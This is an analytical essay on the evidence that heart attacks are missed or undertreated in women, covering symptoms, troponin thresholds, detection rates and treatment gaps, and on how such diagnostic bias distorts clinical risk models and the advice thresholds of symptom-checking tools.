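Data from a larger group of patients in Canada suggest a smaller effect. Between 1998 and 2001, hospitals in Alberta admitted 89.4% of the women and 92.1% of the men whose main diagnosis in the emergency department was a heart attack. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and local income, women had 2.25 times the odds of being sent home (confidence interval 1.75 to 2.90). These patients had all been diagnosed, so the figures describe what doctors did after recognising a heart attack. After adjustment, the women were no more likely than the men to die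 within a year.

### Chest pain and the word "atypical"

One common explanation for missed heart attacks is that women have different symptoms. Nautilus' *New Heart Attack Definitions Could Lead to Better Care for Women* (2026), for example, says that heart attacks in women are often subtler and can cause fatigue, nausea and shortness of breath instead of chest pain.

Studies that question patients as they arrive have produced different results. In *Presenting Symptoms in Men and Women Diagnosed With Myocardial Infarction*, chest pain was the main complaint of 92% of 756 women and 91% of 1,185 men with suspected acute coronary syndrome. Among those found to have had a heart attack caused by coronary artery disease, 77% of the women and 59% of the men had typical symptoms. A 2025 review, *Changing clinical perspectives on sex and healthcare disparities in ischaemic heart disease*, also reports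 chest pain in more than 90% of patients of both sexes. It adds that women may also have sweating, breathlessness or nausea, which can obscure the diagnosis.

These percentages are probably too high, because chest pain is the main reason doctors suspect a heart attack, and someone who arrives with only nausea may never enter such a study. Meta-analyses that pool older and more varied studies find chest pain in roughly three-quarters of women and four-fifths of men with acute coronary syndrome. As expected, chest pain is less common in women, but the difference is small, and most women with the condition have chest pain on either estimate.

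Doctors have long used the word "atypical" for symptoms other than central chest pain, and it came to describe women's symptoms in general. Critics object that it makes the male pattern the standard. A more practical objection is that a doctor who hears "atypical chest pain" may take it to mean "probably not the heart". For that reason, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology recommended in their 2021 chest pain guideline that doctors stop using the term for chest pain in women. The Australian cardiologist Stephen Nicholls told Cassella that it was outdated. Defenders of the older teaching can fairly reply that some women do have heart attacks without chest pain, and that women need to know this. But a woman who learns that female heart attacks feel like tiredness and nausea could wrongly conclude that crushing chest pain is something else.

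Typical symptoms are also less informative than they sound. In *Presenting Symptoms*, having at least three typical features had a likelihood ratio of 1.18 in women and 1.09 in men. With the invented base rates from the earlier examples, that would raise a woman's probability from 5% to just under 6% and a man's from 10% to just under 11%. The features would probably be more informative among people at home, who have not been selected for suspicious symptoms.

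### Troponin thresholds

Hospitals confirm most heart attacks with a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Laboratories usually call a result abnormal if it is above the 99th centile, the level that 99 in 100 healthy people fall below. Healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men. For one widely studied test, the 99th centile is 16 nanograms per litre in women, 34 in men and 26 in the two sexes combined. A woman with a level of 20 therefore has more troponin than almost every healthy woman, but a hospital that uses the combined threshold would call her result normal.

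*Presenting Symptoms* compared an older, less sensitive test, which used a single threshold of 50, with a high-sensitivity test that used separate thresholds for each sex. The older test had missed 27 of the 90 women's heart attacks (30%) and 9 of the 184 men's (5%). Of those 27 women, 20 had typical symptoms. A doctor who listened carefully to them would still have received a reassuring blood result, because the problem was the laboratory threshold.

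The High-STEACS trial tested the same change on a much larger scale. Ten Scottish hospitals switched to the high-sensitivity test with separate thresholds for women and men at different, randomly assigned times, so researchers could compare patients before and after the change. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee et al., 2019) reports the results by sex for 48,282 patients, 47% of them women. The new test raised the number of women diagnosed with heart muscle injury by 42% and the number of men by 6%.

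The trial's 42% increase in women was in heart muscle injury, not heart attacks specifically, because heart failure, kidney disease and severe infections also raise troponin. The trial still showed that the older test had missed far more women than men with damaged hearts.

Better detection did not clearly improve women's outcomes. Among women with heart muscle injury, 18% had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year before the change, and 17% did afterwards. The adjusted comparison was compatible with anything from a small benefit to a moderate harm. After the change, 15% of women with heart muscle injury had a procedure to reopen or bypass a coronary artery, compared with 34% of men, and women were less likely to receive statins and anti-clotting drugs. Doctors may not have acted on the new diagnoses, or many of the newly identified women may have had conditions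 that heart attack treatment does not help. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, a commentator named Hayes said that identifying people at higher risk would achieve little without a plan for reducing that risk.

*Sex-specific high-sensitivity troponin T cut-points have similar safety but lower efficacy* (2024), however, compared separate thresholds for women and men with a shared threshold in emergency patients at eight American sites, using a different troponin test. It found separate thresholds no safer and less efficient. The benefit may therefore depend on which test a hospital uses and how low its shared threshold already is.

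A Canadian trial, CODE-MI, should help settle whether women do better when hospitals use a lower female threshold. It covers 30 hospitals and, like High-STEACS, introduces the change at randomly assigned times. In September 2025, a copy of its registry entry at trials.co still listed it as recruiting.

### Heart attacks without a blocked artery

In some heart attacks, doctors who inject dye into the coronary arteries and take X-ray images find no artery narrowed by half or more. The cause may be a spasm, disease in vessels too small to see on the images, or a clot that has already dissolved. *Sex Differences in the Incidence and Outcomes of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a study of Spanish hospital records, notes that these heart attacks make up a larger share of the total in women than in men. A doctor who thinks of a heart attack as a blocked artery may see no major blockage on the images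 and wrongly conclude that the problem was not the heart.

Spontaneous coronary artery dissection, one cause of heart attacks, can be particularly easy to overlook. The wall of a coronary artery tears, and blood collecting inside the wall squeezes the channel shut. Women make up between 87% and 95% of known cases. Many patients are relatively young and have none of the usual risk factors, so a model built on age, smoking and cholesterol would estimate their risk as very low.

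In August 2026 the leading cardiology societies announced a new edition of the universal definition of heart attack, the criteria that hospitals and researchers share. Goodlede's *New heart attack definition promises better care for women*, which summarises a Guardian report, says the new edition gives more prominence to three kinds of heart attack that are up to ten times more common in women and can follow childbirth, exercise or emotional stress. Good News For The UK's *New universal heart attack definition aims to improve care for women* (2026) highlights separate diagnostic thresholds for men and women, but the two previous editions had already recommended these for troponin. If hospitals now apply the criteria more widely, recorded heart attacks could rise faster in women than in men without any change in women's health.

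### Treatment after diagnosis

The evidence that women receive less treatment for heart disease is stronger than the evidence that doctors miss the disease in women. This is partly because treatment evidence is easier to collect, since researchers can count stents and prescriptions among patients already diagnosed.

A national study of Scottish heart attack patients found that women were 6% less likely than men to have their coronary arteries examined in hospital and 13% less likely to have a narrowed artery opened, usually with a stent. They were also 9% less likely to receive preventive drugs such as statins over the following years, according to Hospital Healthcare. The differences were larger in deprived areas. The researchers' own announcement, the University of Aberdeen's *Women in Scotland do not receive equal treatment to men*, said the shortfall in drugs could put women at greater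 risk of further heart attacks and strokes.

Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria followed 256,901 ambulance call-outs for chest pain between 2015 and 2019, half of them for women. ACP Hospitalist's *Acute chest pain in women vs men treated differently* (2023) reports that women were less likely to receive guideline-recommended care on most measures, from the ambulance through to hospital. Because the study began before diagnosis, it captures unequal treatment among women who might have gone on to be diagnosed. According to the limbic, doctors also diagnosed cardiovascular disease less often in women, though the difference was smaller in patients over 70, as one would expect if women develop the disease later.

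*Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (O'Malley, 2026), a widely reported review from the University of St Andrews, covered 41 papers published between 2018 and 2023 across all of medicine. Of the 29 that adjusted for several other factors, 25 still found a significant difference in treatment between male and female patients. Euronews' *Women offered less intensive treatment than men for same conditions* (2026) presented this as a general pattern of weaker care for women. But counting papers with significant results doesn't measure the size of the differences, and researchers who find no difference may be less likely to publish. The review suggests that unequal treatment is not limited to cardiology, but it adds little to what registries already show about heart attacks.

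Lower treatment rates do not always mean worse care. A stent opens a narrowed artery, so it does not help a woman whose arteries are clear, and doctors often leave a torn artery to heal by itself. The Spanish study cites a suggestion that women have fewer of these procedures partly because they have less atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. It adds that a doctor who expects less disease may order fewer examinations and so make a less accurate diagnosis. These differences in disease are a weaker reason for differences in statin treatment when the patient has narrowed arteries.

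The evidence that weaker treatment causes deaths among women is less certain than headlines suggest. The estimate in the University of Leeds press release *Estimated 8000 women die due to unequal heart attack care* covered about ten years. The researchers thought that differences in care probably explained much of the gap in survival between men and women, but that age, other illnesses, biology and how quickly people sought help might also have contributed. The meta-analysis described in *Changing clinical perspectives* combined 35 studies of STEMI patients whose doctors had opened the blocked artery. After adjustment, women's risk of dying in hospital was nearly 1.5 times men's.

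German data show a much smaller difference. *Sex Differences in the In-Hospital Mortality of Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* examined 9,142 men and 4,128 women in 36 hospitals between 2019 and 2023. More of the women died (8.5% against 7.1%), but they were almost seven years older on average. The excess disappeared after adjustment, with women's odds of death 0.89 times men's (interval 0.77 to 1.04). An earlier nationwide analysis, *Gender differences in acute myocardial infarction*, found adjusted mortality almost 7% higher in women with STEMI and lower in women with NSTEMI. The Victorian researchers also found higher mortality for women with STEMI, but lower mortality for women with chest pain overall. The disadvantage seems to be concentrated in STEMI, where treatment is most urgent and women tend to arrive later.

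### Evidence that much of the gap is real

If emergency departments regularly sent women home during heart attacks, more of those women should die or return with a heart attack soon afterwards. ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) reports these outcomes for 40,979 adults who came to 25 American emergency departments with chest pain in 2021. Within 30 days, 2.4% of the women and 5.2% of the men had died or had a heart attack. Women's odds were still 35% lower after adjustment for cardiovascular risk and the first troponin result. Women were also less likely to be admitted or to have further heart tests, but after adjustment their odds of each were about 7% lower.

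Other emergency data support this. The HEART score helps doctors decide which patients with chest pain can safely go home. In one comparison, 2.1% of the women and 6.5% of the men it classed as low risk had a major cardiac event within six weeks. By these figures, doctors who relied on the score would have been more likely to send home a man in danger than a woman in danger.

This evidence is limited because follow-up studies count only diagnosed heart attacks, and a hospital that misses a woman's heart attack at her first visit may miss it again when she returns. The 25 American departments also followed a standard procedure with a high-sensitivity troponin test, so their results may be better than those of hospitals that leave more to individual doctors. But that study counted deaths from any cause too, and these don't depend on a heart attack being diagnosed.

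In middle age, men die of coronary heart disease at a much higher rate than women. Missed diagnoses seem unlikely to explain all of this difference, since a woman with unrecognised heart disease can still die of it. Cassella notes that cardiovascular disease kills similar numbers of women and men in total. This is consistent with the difference in middle age because the total includes strokes, and more women than men reach the ages at which cardiovascular deaths are most common.

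Death certificates depend on a doctor's judgement, and a doctor who never suspected heart disease in a woman may record another cause, but they still catch cases that other records lack. *Acute myocardial infarction hospital admissions and deaths in England* linked death certificates to hospital records for people who died of a heart attack. Of the 66,490 who had been in hospital within the previous 28 days, a third had no mention of a heart attack in their hospital records. Hospital records alone can therefore miss many fatal heart attacks in the population as a whole. But if they miss the same share in both sexes, the ratio between men and women stays the same, and the second premise holds only if the shares differ.

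### How much of the gap could be missed disease

The recorded ratio of heart disease in men to heart disease in women equals the true ratio multiplied by the detection rate in men and divided by the detection rate in women. Suppose records show 100 heart attacks in a group of men and 50 in an equal number of women of the same age. The table applies different assumptions about missed cases to these figures.

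| Assumption | True cases in men | True cases in women | Share of the recorded gap due to missed disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors miss 5% of women's cases and none of men's | 100 | 53 | About 5% |
| Doctors miss 30% of women's cases and 5% of men's | 105 | 71 | About a third |
| Doctors miss half of women's cases and none of men's | 100 | 100 | All of it |

The first row uses the misdiagnosis rate for women from the chest-pain unit and generously assumes that no men were misdiagnosed. The second row uses the miss rates for the older troponin test in *Presenting Symptoms*. No study of hospital patients described here found rates close to those in the third row.

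The 5% and 30% figures are not a reliable range for how often heart disease in women is missed. The chest-pain unit's doctors corrected their known errors, so the 5% may overstate the share of cases that remained missed there. The 30% is based on 27 women and an outdated test, although the records that developers use still include data from the years of that test. Both figures also leave out people who never reached a hospital. In the English study, about half of those who died of a heart attack had not been in hospital in the previous four weeks.

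A better estimate would require examining men and women regardless of symptoms and comparing the findings with their medical records. St. Pierre, Kaczmarski and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific cardiovascular risk factors in the UK Biobank*, did roughly this with 20,542 volunteers who had undergone heart scans and tracings. For each condition, they divided the number of people who met the diagnostic criteria but had no diagnosis by the number who had one. This ratio was twice as high in women as in men for a mild delay in the heart's electrical signals, and 1.4 times as high for dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens. Neither condition is coronary disease, and the researchers called their figures a first approximation. No sound estimate exists of how much of the recorded gap between men and women in coronary disease, and in the heart attacks it causes,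 is due to missed disease.

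## How missed diagnoses and unequal treatment distort recorded risk

Even without knowing how many of women's cases doctors miss, a developer can work out what missing cases would do to a model. For any group of people, let p be the true risk of the disease, d the detection rate, and f the share of people without the disease whom doctors diagnose with it by mistake. The recorded risk r is then

r = p × d + (1 − p) × f

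In the formula, p × d is the true cases that doctors find, and the rest is healthy people diagnosed by mistake. Diagnosis bias is a difference in d between groups that makes their relative risk look higher or lower in recorded diagnoses than it is.

Suppose the true ten-year risk is 10% in men and 6% in women, and doctors detect 90% of men's cases and 70% of women's, with no false diagnoses. The records then show risks of 9% and 4.2%. Both figures are too low, but women's risk is understated more, so men's risk appears to be 2.1 times women's when it is really 1.7 times. If a guideline recommends a preventive drug at a risk of 5%, a woman at the true average of 6% should be offered it, but a model trained on these records would put her below the threshold. Her true risk would have to reach about 7.1% before the model estimated it at 5%, compared with about 5.6% for a man.

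False diagnoses can hide part of this error. If doctors also gave the diagnosis to 1 in 100 healthy women, the records would show about 51 cases per 1,000 women instead of 42, and the recorded risk would rise to 5.1%. That is closer to the true risk, but the records would still miss 18 real cases, and about 9 of the 51 women recorded as cases would be healthy. A model trained on these records would learn from the wrong diagnosis for both groups.

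### Why checking against the records does not help

Developers normally validate a model on people whose records they did not use to build it. If doctors missed the same share of cases in these records as in the ones used to build the model, its 4.2% prediction for women will match the recorded rate, and the developer can truthfully report perfect calibration within each sex.

*Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models* (Yan, 2025) simulates an extreme case in which two groups have the same true risk, but the records capture nearly every event in one group and only about 27% in the other. It compares a model that uses group membership with one that ignores it. The model that uses it looks far better when judged against the records, with a calibration gap between the groups of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 37 for the other model. But when judged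 against the true risks, it is nearly right for one group and badly wrong for the other. The model that ignores group membership is wrong by the same amount for both groups, so a developer who trusted the records would choose the less fair model.

This does not mean that heart models should leave out sex. In Yan's simulation, sex-like information was useless because the groups had the same true risk. In further simulations, including it was generally better when a group had both a lower true risk and a lower detection rate, as women probably do for heart disease. In the example above, with equal numbers of men and women, a model without sex would give everyone 6.6%, which is 3.4 points too low for men and 0.6 points too high for women. The model with sex has more even errors, at 1 point too low for men and 1.8 points too low for women, although the woman at 6% would get her drug only under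 the model without sex.

More analysis of recorded diagnoses would not reveal women's true risk of heart disease. Identical records showing a 4.2% risk could come from a true risk of 6% with 70% of cases detected, 8.4% with 50% detected, or 4.2% with none missed. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, call the problem "unsolvable with only core predictors and outcomes". Statistical correction is possible only with additional information, such as a record of who had a diagnostic test.

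Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied records of kidney disease testing in 123,460 UK Biobank volunteers. In any six-month period, women without advanced disease had 0.69 times men's odds of having the relevant urine test, after adjustment for age and several illnesses. Diabetes raised the odds of testing about tenfold, because doctors look for kidney disease in people they already consider at risk. This distorted a standard model, in which diabetes doubled the odds of kidney disease. After correction for unequal testing, diabetes raised those odds by only about 50%. The same could happen with heart disease if doctors readily test smokers and people with diabetes but seldom test 50-year-old women who neither smoke nor have diabetes.

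The error becomes visible when everyone has had the same test. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* used an American health survey that asked people whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes, and also tested their blood. The blood tests showed that a model trained on the doctors' diagnoses underestimated diabetes in every racial and ethnic group, and most of all in Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though it took race and ethnicity into account.

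### Measured detection rates for heart attacks

An electrocardiogram (ECG) can sometimes reveal a heart attack from years ago, which no blood test can do, because a large heart attack can leave a lasting change known as a Q wave. Several population studies have therefore recorded ECGs from all participants, with or without symptoms, and counted those who had the change but had never been told they'd had a heart attack.

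PACE-CME's *Larger proportion of incident unrecognized MI in women* (2020) summarises the Lifelines study, which followed 57,276 women and 39,927 men in the Netherlands for a median of 3.8 years. Doctors had diagnosed heart attacks in 139 of the women and 305 of the men. Electrocardiograms suggested another 59 in women and 60 in men, so 30% of women's heart attacks and 16% of men's had gone unrecognised. The difference was widest at ages 40 to 49, at 43% for women and 17% for men, though these percentages must rest on few cases.

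An older Dutch study, *Incidence of recognized and unrecognized myocardial infarction in men and women* (2006), followed 5,148 people aged 55 and over in Rotterdam during the 1990s. More than half of the women's heart attacks went unrecognised. *Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions* (Hummel, van Oortmerssen and colleagues, 2024) found almost no difference between the sexes in HELIUS, a study of 21,614 people from several ethnic groups in Amsterdam.

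*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a Scottish trial of hospital patients, counts type 1 heart attacks, the classic kind caused by coronary artery disease, separately from other heart muscle injury. The older troponin test identified 1,609 type 1 heart attacks in women and 2,904 in men. The newer test, with separate thresholds for women and men, raised the totals to 2,010 and 3,018.

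The table compares the four studies. Its last two columns show the men's crude rate divided by the women's, without adjusting for age.

| Study | Women's heart attacks missed | Men's heart attacks missed | Men's rate ÷ women's, recognised cases | The same, with missed cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 54% | 33% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Lifelines | 30% | 16% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| HELIUS | 21% | 18% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
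| Scottish hospitals, older test | 20% | 4% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Leaving out missed heart attacks exaggerates the ratio of men's heart attacks to women's in all four studies, but men still have more when the missed ones are included. In the three population studies, men also had more unrecognised heart attacks per head than women did. Unrecognised heart attacks make up a larger share of women's total mainly because women have so few recognised ones.

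*Burden of risk factors in women and men with unrecognized myocardial infarction* (van Oortmerssen, Ntlapo and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 14 cohorts, is closer to the Rotterdam and Lifelines results than to those of HELIUS. It found that women made up 48% of people with unrecognised heart attacks but only 34% of those with recognised ones. HELIUS is the outlier, but it had only 37 unrecognised cases in women and relied on people's own reports of past heart attacks. Its results also varied between ethnic groups. Among participants of Dutch origin, 42% of women's heart attacks and 28% of men's had gone unrecognised. Among those of Turkish origin, the share was lower in women than in men.

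Tracings are a crude way to find old heart attacks. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* warns that Q waves can appear for other reasons and recommends confirming the finding with a scan. False positives would inflate the unrecognised share more in women than in men. If tracings falsely showed a heart attack in 1 in 2,000 people of each sex in Lifelines, about 29 of the 59 unrecognised heart attacks in women would be false, and 20 of the 60 in men. The unrecognised share would then fall to 18% in women and 12% in men. Tracings also miss many small heart attacks. The same document reports that systematic heart scans find an unrecognised heart attack in about one in five people over 70, so the true detection rates could be lower in both sexes.

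The evidence is stronger for the extra heart attacks that the newer troponin test finds. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* followed patients for a year. In that time, 25% of the women whose heart attack only the newer test had identified died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of those whom both tests had identified and 4% of women without a heart attack. Few of the additional diagnoses can therefore have been false alarms in healthy women, although troponin also rises in other serious illnesses.

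A developer who has only the records must choose between these detection rates. In UK Biobank, *Sex-based differences in risk factors for incident myocardial infarction and stroke* found 1.06 recorded heart attacks per 1,000 women a year and 3.04 per 1,000 men. The true figure for women would be about 1.3 at the HELIUS detection rate and 2.3, more than twice the recorded figure, at the Rotterdam rate.

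The right choice also depends on the kind of tool. *Challenges of Ascertaining National Trends in the Incidence of Coronary Heart Disease* lists three reasons why a heart attack goes undiagnosed: the person has no symptoms, has symptoms but does not seek care, or seeks care but is not tested. A ten-year risk calculator should count all three groups, but a symptom checker should leave out the first, because people who feel nothing will not consult it. In Lifelines, people with unrecognised heart attacks reported no more symptoms than people without one, at least when the study asked, so applying the Lifelines detection rates to women with chest pain could overcorrect.

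### How unequal treatment can push the other way

Missed diagnoses make women's recorded risk too low, but unequal treatment can make it too high compared with men's. Suppose that untreated men and women both have a 10% risk of a heart attack, that a drug cuts the risk by 30%, and that doctors give it to 60% of men and 40% of women. The recorded risk would then be 8.2% for men and 8.8% for women, even if every heart attack were diagnosed.

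| Per 1,000 people | Heart attacks among the treated | Heart attacks among the untreated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 8.2% |
| Women | 28 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 8.8% |

If women and men have the same untreated risk but doctors prescribe less treatment to women, women appear to be at higher risk. The observed figure is usual-care risk, the risk people have given the treatment they ordinarily receive. It equals u × (1 − t × e), where u is the untreated risk, t is the share of people treated and e is the proportion by which treatment cuts the risk.

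The two distortions can occur together. With the earlier detection rates of 90% for men and 70% for women, recorded risk would be 7.4% for men and 6.2% for women, so women would again appear to be at lower risk. The errors would cancel only if doctors detected about 84% of women's cases.

In practice, the effect of treatment may be smaller than in the table. Hummel and colleagues found that 41% of men and 28% of women with a recognised heart attack were taking all three recommended kinds of preventive drug. If those drugs together cut risk by 30%, an untreated risk of 10% would fall to 8.8% in men and 9.2% in women. Detection rates of 90% and 70% produce a much larger difference.

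Missed diagnosis also leads to missed treatment. In the same study, 3.6% of the men with an unrecognised heart attack took all three kinds of drug, and none of the women did. A woman whose heart attack went unrecognised has close to the untreated risk of a second one. If doctors recognise the second, her records show it as her first, with no history of heart disease.

Which risk a tool should estimate depends on the decision. Usual-care risk suits a health service that wants to know how many heart attacks to expect. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know their untreated risk, because a low risk produced by the drug is no reason to stop taking it. Developers can allow for drugs that people already take, as PREVENT does, but that does not cover drugs that doctors first prescribe during the following ten years.

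The same problem affects advice about emergencies. A score such as GRACE predicts deaths among patients receiving hospital care. A woman at home with chest pain is deciding whether to seek that care, and if she is having a heart attack, her risk without it is probably higher. Hospital records cannot show how much higher, because they include only people who went to hospital.

### How the choice of outcome changes the error

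Detection rates, false diagnoses and the effect of treatment all vary with the event that a model predicts. Diagnosing angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed coronary arteries, probably depends most on a doctor's judgement, because a GP may record it from the patient's description alone. A doctor can mistake a woman's angina for anxiety, or her indigestion for angina, so the records can contain both missed and false diagnoses.

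The available evidence does not clearly support the expectation that this leaves women with fewer diagnoses of coronary disease. *The gender specific frequency of risk factor and CHD diagnoses* (Yawn, Wollan and colleagues, 2007) examined ten years of medical records for 150 women and 148 men in one Minnesota county who had a first heart attack between 1995 and 2000. Before the heart attack, doctors had already diagnosed coronary disease in 52% of the women and 30% of the men. The women were almost nine years older on average, which gave doctors more time to find the disease, and the study left out anyone whose heart attack went unrecognised. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors generally overlook coronary disease in women until it causes a heart attack.

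The UK Biobank comparison of risk calculators points to the same conclusion. QRISK3 counts angina as an event and SCORE2 does not, yet the ratio of men's risk to women's was slightly lower under QRISK3's definition. If doctors were missing angina in women far more often than they missed heart attacks in women, including angina should have raised the ratio, other things being equal. But QRISK3's definition differs in other ways too, and false diagnoses of angina in women could also lower the ratio.

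A hospital diagnosis of heart attack is better supported, because it normally requires a troponin result. But it still depends on which test was in use at the time, as the two Scottish ratios show. Hospital records also leave out people who die before reaching hospital.

Death from any cause is the outcome least likely to be missing from records, and recording it does not require anyone to judge whether heart disease was responsible. This makes it a useful check on the other outcomes. But it is a poor basis for a heart model because most people die of something else, so the model would partly predict deaths from cancer and dementia. If doctors treat men's heart disease more intensively than women's, men's deaths will also understate how much disease they had.

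If the outcome is restricted to coronary deaths, it again depends on the judgement of whoever completes the death certificate. That person can miss a coronary death or wrongly record another death as coronary. Suppose 200 of 1,000 deaths among women are coronary. If certificates give another cause for 40 of them and wrongly give coronary disease for 40 of the other 800, the recorded total is still correct, but a fifth of the women counted died of something else. The balance between these errors could also change with age. A doctor who cannot tell why a very old patient died may record heart disease as the most likely cause, and more women than men reach that age. A doctor certifying the sudden death of a 45-year-old woman may be less inclined to consider heart disease.

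### Too few women, or the wrong target

A shortage of women in the data, which critics often blame for a model's failures in women, is a different problem from diagnosis bias. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) cites a model for sudden kidney injury that performed worse in women, who made up only 6.38% of the 703,782 patients in its training data. With so few women, a model's estimates for them are less precise, and it may rely on patterns that hold mainly in men. Adding more women's records should help with this, but it would not correct for missed diagnoses. If the true rate were 6% and only 70% of cases were detected, records of ten million women would produce a very precise estimate of 4.2%.

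Mihan and colleagues report that leaving out sex barely reduced the disparity between men and women in the large American study. The researchers also tried rebalancing the data. Making the groups the same size did not significantly reduce the disparity. Giving each group the same proportion of cases did reduce it between the sexes, but made the models less accurate. A shortage of women in the data was therefore probably not the main cause. The study cannot show whether missed diagnoses were the main cause, because its outcomes came from the same health records.

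A developer can also choose the wrong thing to predict. The best-known example comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Chen and colleagues note that models of this kind, applied to millions of patients, excluded Black patients whose health was similar to that of the white patients they selected.

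The program would have produced the same result even if its cost data had been perfectly accurate. Diagnosis bias, by contrast, would disappear if doctors found every case. The distinction is not absolute, since a doctor's diagnosis is itself a stand-in for the disease, and *Designing Equitable Algorithms* uses the term "label bias" for any mismatch between the recorded outcome and the real target. But the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A heart model that counted stent procedures as its outcome would repeat the mistake the program made with costs. Women receive fewer stents than men even after a diagnosis, and some of the women who go without one need it, so a complete and accurate list of procedures would still understate how many women have narrowed arteries.

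## How a probability becomes cautious or incautious advice

Even a model with complete data and the right target produces only a probability. The third premise, that a tool turns a woman's lower probability into less urgent advice, depends on whether the tool has an action threshold and where the developer sets it.

### Where an action threshold comes from

Let p be the probability that someone is having a heart attack. Let H be the harm that a person with a heart attack avoids by going to hospital, and C the cost of a visit by someone who is not having one. Sending everyone whose probability is p avoids an average of p × H of harm per person and costs an average of (1 − p) × C. Emergency care is therefore the better advice when

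p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (H + C)

If H is 49 times C, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. At 2%, sending 50 people helps one and gives 49 a needless visit, so the benefit to the one equals the total burden on the 49. The threshold would be 10% if H were 9 times C, and 0.5% if H were 199 times C. The probability of a harmless condition, such as a panic attack, does not appear in the formula.

Pauker and Kassirer set out this kind of reasoning for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should do nothing further below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test between the two. Advice to go to hospital with chest pain is mostly advice to have tests, so the testing threshold is the relevant one for a self-directed tool.

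The figure of 2% has some basis in heart medicine. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* (Kline, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a testing threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome. That threshold applies to patients already in an emergency department who have had a heart tracing. For someone at home, a needless visit also requires travel and time, which would raise the threshold, but that person has not had a reassuring tracing.

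### A correct probability with the wrong advice

Suppose that a man and a woman report the same symptoms, and that a perfectly calibrated model gives these probabilities:

| | Heart attack | Panic attack | Advice based on the likeliest cause | Advice based on a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 20% | 15% | Emergency care | Emergency care |
| Woman | 10% | 30% | Stay at home | Emergency care |

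The woman's risk is half the man's but still five times the threshold. Among 1,000 women like her, 100 are having a heart attack. With H at 49 times C, keeping them all at home does as much harm as 4,900 needless visits, while sending them all in causes 900 needless visits. The tool that bases its advice on the most likely cause therefore advises her wrongly, even though every number in the table is right.

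Women can have a lower probability of heart disease than men and still receive the same advice. Kline and colleagues matched emergency patients to earlier patients with the same eight characteristics, including age, sex, race and the result of the heart tracing. One common profile covered people over 50 whom the hospitals had recorded as white, Asian or other, with no known heart disease, no sweating and a normal tracing. The probability of acute coronary syndrome was 12% for the men and 6% for the women, so with a 2% threshold the advice would be to test both.

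Another fault of ranking is that the order depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. If the program split the woman's 30% equally among four anxiety disorders, each would have 7.5%, and heart attack could top her list at 10% even though her risk had not changed.

Developers can consider how dangerous a condition is when deciding whether to display it. In the Babylon design that Razzaki and colleagues described, a condition had to pass a threshold based on both its probability and its severity. But GPs rated the lists of conditions more highly when the researchers adjusted the thresholds to make the lists shorter. A company that relied on such ratings could drop unlikely but dangerous conditions, because they lengthen the list and the patient usually doesn't have them.

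Average accuracy is also a poor guide to a model's safety, because the model with the best score can miss more emergencies than one ranked below it. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models on 400 real emergency chest-pain cases, in which the models had to order tests as a doctor would. The model with the best average score missed 30% of the time-critical conditions, such as heart attack, while a model with a slightly lower score missed 24.5%. The difference is only about eight of 139 cases, so chance could explain it.

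The third premise is therefore true of a tool that bases its advice on the most likely cause. It is not necessarily true of a tool with a low threshold, except for women whose estimated risk is close to that threshold.

### Close to the threshold

If a woman's risk is 1.5% according to the records, but doctors detect only 70% of cases in women like her, her true risk is 1.5% ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1%. With a threshold of 2%, a tool that relies on the records would tell her to stay at home, while one that used her true risk would send her to hospital. At this detection rate, the records would lead to the wrong advice for any woman with a true risk between 2% and about 2.9%.

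On average, a mistake this close to the threshold does much less harm than the one in the earlier example. Among 1,000 women with a true risk of 2.1%, about 21 are having a heart attack. Keeping all 1,000 at home does more harm than sending them in, but the difference is equivalent to only about 70 needless visits, compared with 4,000 when the risk was 10%. The total harm also depends on how many people are near the threshold, and there may be many. Of the 7,059 patients on whom Kline and colleagues tested their method, 42% had an estimated probability between 2% and 10%, and 24% were below 2%.

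The data also include a group in which men and women fall on opposite sides of a 2% threshold. Among patients aged 39 to 50, again recorded as white, Asian or other and with no warning signs, the probability was 4% for men and 1% for women. If those figures are right, the formula implies testing only the men. The women's true risk would reach 2% only if doctors had missed about half of the women's cases.

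Besides missed diagnosis, the study's definition of acute coronary syndrome could introduce error into that 1%. Kline and colleagues counted a patient as having the syndrome if, within 30 days, the patient had a heart attack, died, or had a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery. Of the 601 patients in the test group who met this definition, at least 161 had neither died nor had a heart attack, so they must have qualified through a procedure. Women receive fewer of these procedures, only partly for good medical reasons, so the definition could understate their risk, though probably not by half.

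### When a likelier diagnosis displaces a dangerous one

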